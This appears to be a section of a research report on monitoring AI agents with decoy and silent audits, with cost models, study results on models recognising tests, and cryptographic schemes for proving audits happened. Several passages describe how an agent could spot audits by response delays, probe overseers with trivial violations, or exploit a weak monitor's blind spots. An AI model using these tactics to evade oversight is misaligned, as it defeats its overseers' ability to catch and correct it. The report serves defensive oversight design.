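### Tests built from real usage

If invented details expose a test, one built from real usage should be harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model under test write the next reply. They compared these simulations with real use and with traditional tests, using GPT-5.2 to write the replies and, separately, to judge them.

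| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls it a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming (alignment tests only) | 62–76% | 0.12% |

In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

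Agents are harder to simulate because they open files and call other software, and an unreleased model can't safely do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the responses to these actions, then asked a third to pick the real record from a pair. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent responses can still expose a simulation built from real conversations, and that newer models may recognize a setting as artificial even if it convinced older ones.

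Souly and colleagues distinguished two reasons a model might recognise a test. The task may be suspicious, or the environment may be, for instance because a simulated user talks unnaturally. They summarised tasks that their own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recreated them in a simulator. When models compared a recreated task with the original record, most did worse than chance, and the best identified the simulation 62% of the time. They then used the same simulator for tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and every model judged these more test-like than real use, because of the task rather than the environment.

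Progress has been slower without a supply of real tasks. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the model running a test drafted several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic. The researchers then showed the model under test a finished test alongside a real conversation and measured how often it judged the test more realistic. A perfect imitation would score 50%.

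| Model under test | Ordinary tests | Refined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Copying the instructions and tool descriptions of a real coding product also helped, and the two methods worked best together. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using the same amount of computing on much longer tests, with 235 steps instead of 30. These provoked more misbehaviour but were less realistic. The researchers recommend longer tests for finding as many problems as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game tests, and more realistic tests when gaming is the main worry.

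### What carries over to decoys

The task, user and files in a test are usually invented, and any of them can look wrong. A decoy audit can be attached to a real action, taken for a real user with real files. If a coin toss decides which of the chosen actions get a real audit, as described earlier, the agent can't use the task to tell real audits from decoys. The only clues left are in the review itself, such as the small difference in delay in the earlier timing example.

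Models almost always recognize traditional tests, but that is a poor guide to how often they would recognize decoys. The recreated staff tasks of Souly and colleagues are a closer match, although they still ran in a simulated environment, and a decoy needs to imitate much less.

It also has to meet a stricter standard. The next table shows what different AUROC scores would mean for an agent trying to tell audited jobs from unaudited ones. The table uses the running example's 10% audit rate and 5% deterrence threshold, and assumes that the agent's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of job.

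| AUROC | Where a similar score occurred | Unaudited jobs with an apparent audit risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Best model on recreated staff tasks | 6.5% |
| 0.76 | Weakest of the 12 models tested by Li and colleagues | 40% |
| 0.89 | Strongest of the 12 | 67% |
| 0.95 | Best model on agents' work in 2025 | 80% |

The first score is accuracy in choosing between two records, which is roughly the same quantity. An agent that did only slightly better than chance would still find some jobs where a violation was worth the risk. The last column is calculated. None of these models was looking for audits.

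The web essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems, and considers a model that recognises most but not all tests. Imperfect recognition also matters for audits, because an agent that wants to break a rule has to be confident that a job is not under audit. Suppose it recognises 99% of audited jobs and wrongly suspects 5% of the others. A job that looks safe then has a 0.12% chance of being under audit. That risk won't deter an agent that would lose 19 times what it could gain, but it would deter one that would lose about 860 times what it could gain, perhaps because a single discovery would end its deployment.

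The studies could also understate how well a deployed agent would tell decoy audits from real ones, because their models judged each record in isolation, while an agent with memory could compare thousands of reviews of its own work. But they could overstate it too, because the models had whole transcripts, and an agent has to decide partway through a job.

An overseer could test whether an agent can tell decoys from real audits by recording both for similar actions by that agent, then asking it to sort them. Williams and colleagues alternated between improving their simulation and improving the model that tried to detect it, and the same procedure would suit decoys. The overseer would need to repeat the test for each new model. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring only if the agent had tried its best, so the overseer should check the result with a separate classifier that has no incentive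 to underperform.

### When only real audits have consequences

A model may also recognize a test by its missing consequences. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no effect. A decoy attached to a real action avoids this because the mail still arrives and the file still changes, but the overseer doesn't react to a violation.

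An agent can exploit this by testing the overseer with something trivial. Suppose that half of the jobs that look audited really are, that the overseer treats all ten actions in a job the same way, and that a real audit catches everything. A serious violation in such a job is worth $0.5g - 0.5 \times 19g = -9g$, so the agent behaves. But it could first commit a trivial violation that costs only $\ell$ if caught. If the overseer reacts, the agent behaves for the rest of the job. If not, the job is a decoy and the serious violation is safe. The plan is worth

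$$0.5g - 0.5\ell,$$

which is positive whenever $\ell$ is less than $g$. Mild penalties for small violations, which seem fair and sensible, make it cheap to find the decoys.

This tactic works less well when audits are imperfect. If a real audit catches a trivial violation only 80% of the time, a trivial violation that draws no reaction still leaves a 16.7% chance that the audit is real, which is enough to deter a serious violation. After two trivial violations draw no reaction, the chance falls to 3.8%, which is too low to deter one, as long as the audit's misses are independent of each other.

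The overseer can get the same protection on purpose by stepping in immediately for serious violations but waiting until the job is over to respond to small ones. The agent then learns nothing from silence during the job. The later correction still reveals that the job had a real audit, which gives an agent with memory a labelled example. Reporting corrections in weekly batches, without naming the jobs, would make such examples less useful, as would a fresh random draw for each action to decide whether its audit is real.

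Another option is to run a quick automatic check on the decoys and respond to any violations it finds. The agent could then expose a decoy only by committing a violation that the quick check would miss but a full audit would catch. However, each decoy would become a weak audit and use some of the resources of a real one.

Even an agent that follows every rule can sometimes tell a real audit from a decoy, because reviewers sometimes question harmless actions. If they query 5% of them, a real audit of ten harmless actions has a 40% chance of producing at least one query. Decoys produce none, so a query proves that the audit is real. If half of all audits are real, one that produces no query has a 37% chance of being real. The overseer could add queries to decoys at the same rate, but the agent, and sometimes its user, would then spend time answering unnecessary questions.

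## A worked budget for an AI agent service

The service in this section and its prices are invented. Its agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and the overseer has $500 a day to spend on checking them. An audit costs $5 and always catches a violation, while a decoy costs $0.10. As in the running example, a violation stops being worthwhile once the risk of an audit reaches 5%.

The overseer decides at random, separately for each action, whether to audit it. If the whole budget goes to audits, it covers 100 of them, an audit rate of 10%. That would be twice the threshold if the agent couldn't tell which actions were under audit. But the trace appears early enough for the agent to react. When the agent opens a draft e-mail, for example, the checking system starts reading it, and the agent's next reply comes back late. The agent can then change the draft before sending it, or send something harmless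 and save the violation for another draft.

### An agent that can wait

If every audit causes this delay, partial decoys only make the safe drafts rarer, as in the earlier examples. Suppose the overseer puts decoys on 90% of unaudited actions. The $500 then pays for about 83 audits and 825 decoys, which leaves 92 unmarked actions a day, or about one in every 11. With decoys on 99% of unaudited actions, nine unmarked ones remain each day. An agent working round the clock would wait less than three hours for one on average.

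In the hospital example, warnings halved violations because the intruder had only one opportunity. An agent that can wait loses only time by waiting, so partial decoys don't deter it.

Game theorists have calculated how much this kind of waiting can help an attacker. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) solves a model in which a patroller protects several locations and has to pass through a central base between them. An attacker needs some time undisturbed at one location. If an attack takes two periods, the patroller can visit only one location during it, so with ten locations she stops at most 10% of attacks.

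That result assumes she wears plain clothes. If she wears a uniform, the attacker can go to the location early and watch her come and go. His best plan is to attack in the second period of her absence, because in the first she is at her base and could come straight back, but by the second there is about an even chance that she is at another location. Her best response is to stay at the base about half the time to be less predictable, and even then she stops only 2.6% of attacks. With many locations, the uniform cuts interceptions to a quarter of what they would be in plain clothes.

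Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, found that uniformed patrollers walking around a boundary can detect as many attacks as undercover ones if the defender randomizes their spacing suitably. An attacker who has just seen one patroller pass still has to worry about the next. The AI agent doesn't have this worry, because it can tell from the delay whether the action it is about to take is being audited. Changing the audit schedule won't help as long as every audit causes a delay the agent can notice before it acts.

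### Covering every action

The overseer can remove the safe actions by delaying all of them. Let $p$ be the audit rate that the budget would buy without decoys, and $k$ the cost of a decoy as a share of the cost of an audit. If the overseer audits a share $a$ of actions and puts a decoy on each of the others, the cost per action, measured in audits, is $a + (1-a)k$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives the audit rate under full cover:

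$$a = \frac{p-k}{1-k}.$$

In the example, the audit rate without decoys is 10% and a decoy costs 2% as much as an audit, so full cover gives

$$a = \frac{0.10-0.02}{1-0.02} \approx 8.2\%.$$

The budget covers about 82 audits for $408 and 918 decoys for $92. The overseer gives up 18 audits, and in return every action carries a risk above the 5% threshold.

This works less well as the service grows, because every additional action needs at least a decoy. The budget stays at $500 in the next table.

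| Actions a day | Audit rate without decoys | Audit rate under full cover |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1% | unaffordable |

Full cover meets the threshold up to about 1,450 actions a day. At 5,000, decoys use up the whole budget and leave nothing for audits. At 10,000, putting a decoy on every action would cost $1,000 a day, twice the overseer's budget. Full cover with a 5% audit rate at that volume would cost $3,450 a day, including $2,500 for audits.

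The overseer should also aim for slightly more than 5%, because at exactly 5% the agent neither gains nor loses by violating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an auditor who checks claims for benefits or credit, and assumes that claimants who would do equally well by lying or telling the truth do whatever is worst for the auditor. In some cases the auditor can then get as close as it likes to the best policy but never reach it, because claimants lie at the exact point of indifference.

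The 8.2% also assumes perfect decoys. In the earlier timing example, an agent judging from a single reply told decoys from real audits 55% of the time. Suppose this agent recognises 55% of decoys and mistakes 45% of real audits for decoys. It then labels 505 of the 918 decoys as decoys, along with 37 of the 82 audits, so an action with that label has a

$$\frac{37}{37+505} \approx 6.8\%$$

chance of being under audit. The deterrent survives this, but it would fail if the agent were right about 63% of the time. That isn't much of a margin, since the best model in the tests by Souly and colleagues picked out recreated staff tasks 62% of the time.

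An agent could also wait for an unusually fast reply. With the delays from the timing example, about 2.4% of decoys, or 22 a day, would come back fast enough to bring the apparent risk below 5%. The gain would usually be small, because most of these actions would still look almost risky enough to deter a violation. At an apparent risk of 4%, a violation is worth only a fifth of what it would be with no risk. Still, this possibility is a reason to keep the audit rate well above the threshold when the decoys are imperfect.

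Audits that miss violations use up the same margin. At 8.2%, audits can miss at most about 39% of violations, even if the agent can't recognise any decoys.

### When the trace is unreliable

A real trace may be less clear than the one assumed so far. Some audits finish quickly, and some unaudited actions are slow for unrelated reasons. Suppose the agent has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the overseer spends the whole $500 on audits, an average day looks like this:

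| | Looks audited | Looks unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 90 | 10 |
| Not audited | 90 | 810 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an action which looks unaudited is under audit anyway is

$$\frac{10}{10+810} \approx 1.2\%.$$

A 1.2% chance of audit is far too low to deter the agent. But ten audits a day go unnoticed, so partial decoys now help, as they did earlier alongside silent audits. To raise the chance to 5%, the overseer has to cut the 810 quiet unaudited actions to 190. It can't predict which actions will look slow anyway, so it has to put decoys on about 77% of all unaudited actions, which takes 689 decoys and costs about $69.

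The alternative is to buy more audits, but nine out of ten of them will be visible, so only a tenth add to the risk of a quiet action. Reaching 5% this way takes about 221 more audits, which cost about $1,107. Decoys are therefore the cheaper option as long as one costs less than

$$\frac{1107}{689} \approx 1.61$$

dollars. At $0.10 they are far below that.

These figures hold only if the agent notices the delay from every decoy. If decoys imitate real audits closely, 10% of them will go unnoticed too. The overseer then needs decoys on 86% of unaudited actions, at a cost of $77.50, and the break-even price falls to $1.43.

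The comparison depends strongly on how clear the trace is. The next table again assumes that the agent notices every decoy. The false-alarm rate stays at 10% in every row except the last, where the trace is perfectly clear.

| Hit rate | Audit risk of a quiet action | Cost of enough decoys | Cost of enough extra audits | Break-even price of a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | none needed | none needed | – |
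| 75% | 3.0% | $37 | $296 | $0.80 |
| 90% | 1.2% | $69 | $1,107 | $1.61 |
| 99% | 0.1% | $88 | $3,628 | $4.13 |
| 100%, no false alarms | 0% | $90 | $4,500 | $5.00 |

The overseer needs decoys or extra audits only when the hit rate is above about 57%, and beyond that point the cost of extra audits rises much faster than the cost of decoys. If the trace is perfectly clear, extra audits help only if the overseer audits everything. An overseer should therefore measure the trace before buying decoys. Reducing the hit rate from 90% to 50%, perhaps by giving the agent coarser timestamps, might be cheaper than decoys or extra audits.

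These sums are all on top of the $500. If the overseer has to pay for the decoys out of the $500, it can reach a 5% risk on quiet actions with about 85 audits and 735 decoys. Full cover means giving up only about four more audits and raises the risk on every action to 8.2%, so there is little reason to stop partway when decoys are this cheap.

### Silent audits

Silent audits need no decoys. At $5 each, the overseer could do 100 a day and give every action a 10% chance of being audited. Silent audits beat full cover as long as each costs less than about $6.12, which is about 22% more than an ordinary audit. The extra might pay for copying and storing the agent's logs. This margin grows with the number of actions, since full cover needs more decoys. At 1,400 actions a day, silent audits could cost 36% more than ordinary ones and still match full cover.

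But a review can't be silent if somebody has to approve the action first, as with a payment or a message that nobody can take back.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model for deciding which actions to hold for approval. The overseer pays for each review and bears the expected harm from each unreviewed action, which grows because unreviewed errors compound. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, which is $5 in the invented service, the overseer should review every action of that kind. If the harm is about a third of that cost, reviewing about a fifth of actions is enough.

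Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual, and nobody has estimated its parameters. It also leaves out deterrence, because it assumes that an AI agent has no interests of its own and that a review prevents harm only in the action reviewed. The model can help an overseer decide which actions to hold, but not how many of the others to audit.

Their book adds that the law requires some actions to be reviewed regardless of cost, such as decisions with legal effects on a person under European data protection law. These actions need no decoys because the overseer reviews all of them. If 20 of the 1,000 actions fall under such a rule, reviewing them costs $100, and the remaining $400 gives the other 980 full cover at an audit rate of 6.3%.

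Most services will have a mixture of actions. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are outside e-mails, which the overseer has to check before they go out, and that it can review the other 900 later from logs. For $59, it can hold all 100 e-mails, audit ten and use the other 90 as decoys. The remaining $441 pays for 88 silent audits of the other actions. Each e-mail then has a 10% chance of being audited and every other action has a 9.8% chance. Both are well above the threshold, and higher than the 8.2% chance under full cover for the whole service.

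### What reviews cost now

The $5 audit was an assumption, and current prices for reviews by AI models suggest that it is high for a simple check and low for a thorough one. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) read and $20 per million written. The page's example coding session reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. A review of that size would cost $0.50. It would cost $0.25 in deferred batches, which suit silent audits, and $1.00 in a faster mode that would shorten the wait for a held action. Silent review by a model can therefore cost half as much as ordinary live review, and it would still be cheaper than full cover if it cost 22% more than live review.

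At $0.50 a review, the overseer could audit all 1,000 actions for $500 a day and wouldn't need decoys. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 could do a review of the same size for about $0.0125, an eighth of the assumed price of a decoy. It would miss more violations, but checking every action weakly can deter an agent as well as checking a few thoroughly. Reviewing all 1,000 actions with the small model would cost $12.50 a day, and if it caught only a random tenth of violations, the agent would still face a 10% chance of being caught for each one.

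This plan is weak because a model's mistakes aren't random. An agent that learned which violations the small model never notices could commit only those, with no risk of being caught however many actions the model checked. An expensive audit of an unpredictable selection of actions protects against this, and decoys are worth considering for this kind of audit.

Anthropic's *Code Review* gives an average cost of $15 to $25 for a thorough review. Several AI agents examine a proposed set of code changes, which takes 20 minutes on average. At $20 a review, the invented overseer could afford 25 reviews a day without cover, or 20 with full cover, for an audit rate of 2%. Auditing 5% of actions with full cover would cost $1,095 a day. But a set of code changes usually contains many actions. If each of the 100 daily jobs in the running example ended in one set of changes, $500 would pay for reviewing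 a quarter of the jobs.

Human review has no comparable list price. At an assumed $50 an hour, $5 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time, which might be enough to read an e-mail but not to follow a long coding job.

The price of a decoy depends mostly on how long the user has to wait. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, $0.10 covers a 12-second delay, and the break-even price of $1.61 covers a little over three minutes. If reviews took as long as the one in *Code Review*, decoys would have to last 20 minutes to match them. Under full cover, 918 such decoys a day would add up to 306 hours of waiting. The service in *Code Review* avoids this wait because it doesn't block code changes while it runs, but it posts its findings as comments, so an agent that reads them can tell that a review took place.

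An agent costs little to run during a delay. For agents that Anthropic hosts, the hourly charge stops while the agent waits for somebody to confirm an action. But a long wait can add a cost if the system saves money by keeping text the agent has already read in a temporary store, which lasts five minutes by default. If the wait outlasts the store, an Opus 5.5 agent with 40,000 stored tokens has to load them again for $0.20, twice the assumed price of a decoy. Reading them from the store would have cost less than a cent. A store that lasts an hour is available at a higher price.

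### Proving that the audits are real

Full cover makes it easy for an overseer to cheat. The overseer saves $4.90 each time it replaces an audit with a decoy, and neither the agent nor its users can see the difference. Replacing all 82 audits would cut the daily cost from $500 to $100, and a contractor paid a fixed fee for the audits could keep the savings. Silent audits have the same problem, since nobody would notice if the overseer skipped them.

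In the model by Das, Yu and Zhang, the auditor commits to its audit rates in advance, and the claimants believe it. But once everyone is honest, the audits cost money and find nothing, so an auditor that could secretly stop would be tempted to. An agent that suspected this would no longer have a reason to behave.

Cryptography can make the promise checkable. Before the day starts, the overseer can publish a *sealed commitment*, a short code computed from a secret file. The code doesn't reveal the file, but if the overseer later opens the commitment by showing the file, anyone can recompute the code to check that the file hasn't changed. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) uses this method for a service that searches several customers' documents. Before an audit period begins, the provider publishes codes for its privacy settings and for the secret random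 number that will drive its system, so it can't change either afterwards.

An AI overseer could seal its random draws in the same way, but it would still need to show that it hadn't picked convenient numbers before sealing them. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a method in which several parties each seal a random number and open it only after all the seals are in. The result is the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and the numbers 412, 950 and 77, the sum is 1,439 and the result is 439. If even one party picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the others do. For audits, the parties would have to open their numbers to the overseer alone, because the agent mustn't learn the result before it acts.

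This proves which actions the overseer should have audited, but not that it audited them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol the overseer could use to prove that. The protocol is meant to let the owner of a secret AI test show that the test is sound by revealing a random sample of its questions. Nobody has yet used it for decoy audits, so the following is an adaptation.

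At the end of each day, the overseer writes a record for each of the 1,000 actions, stating whether it got an audit or a decoy and including the reviewer's signed findings if it was audited. The overseer seals each record separately by computing a code from the record and a random string called a *salt*. Without the salt, somebody who knew the action could compute the code for a decoy record and check whether it matched. The overseer then registers the list of codes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that no single party controls determines which 100 records the overseer must open to an outside checker.

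If the overseer faked ten of its 82 audits, the checker would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the fakes. With 50 fakes the chance is 99.6%, but with one it is only 10%. The overseer is now an inspectee too, so the deterrence threshold from the start of the report applies to it. Karamuk and colleagues make the same calculation and find that, at a rate of 10%, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain. An overseer that gains $4.90 from a fake audit would need to expect a penalty of about $44, which shouldn't be hard to write into a contract. An overseer that wanted to hide a serious violation would have much more to gain, so deterring it would take a much larger penalty.

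The overseer could also register five versions of the same list with different salts, wait for the random numbers and show the checker only a version in which the fakes stayed hidden. This would raise its chance of getting away with ten fakes from 35% to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the parties agree on a name for each list in advance, such as the service and the date, and allowing each server to register only one list per name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

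An overseer that dislikes the result could also claim that a server failed and ask to start again. The checker should query the servers directly for what they registered, and fail the check if the list is incomplete or the overseer doesn't open a selected record. Under this rule, an honest overseer will sometimes fail a check because a server really did break down.

The protocol can't show that the list is complete, so an overseer could leave an awkward action off it. To detect omissions, the checker can compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the mail server's log. The protocol also can't show that a review was careful. A language model could write convincing findings for an audit that never happened, so the checker would have to repeat some audits and compare the results.

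Sealing adds almost nothing to the budget. The list of codes for 1,000 actions takes up about 67 kilobytes, and in tests, a laptop sealed a list 100 times as long in a fifth of a second. But if the checker repeats every audit among the records it opens, the average cost per audit rises from $5 to $5.50, and the audit rate under full cover falls from 8.2% to 7.4%.

Opening the records also reveals whether each delay came from an audit or a decoy, which the decoys were meant to hide. After 30 days, the checker would have about 245 labelled audits and 2,755 labelled decoys. If these records reached the agent or its successor's training data, either model could learn to tell audits from decoys. The records may also contain users' private e-mails.

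If a single random number determined the whole day's draws, opening it would be worse, because it would reveal the label of every action. The overseer can avoid this by sealing a separate number for each action, so it can open one without revealing the others. The unopened records stay secret, but the length of the list, the share to be opened and any descriptions attached to the list are public from the start. The overseer should therefore publish one list for all actions, since separate lists for audits and decoys would reveal how many there were of each.

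The safest arrangement is to open the records only to the checker, who then publishes whether the overseer kept to its announced audit rate. Users and regulators then have to trust the checker instead of the overseer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the agent would believe the checker.
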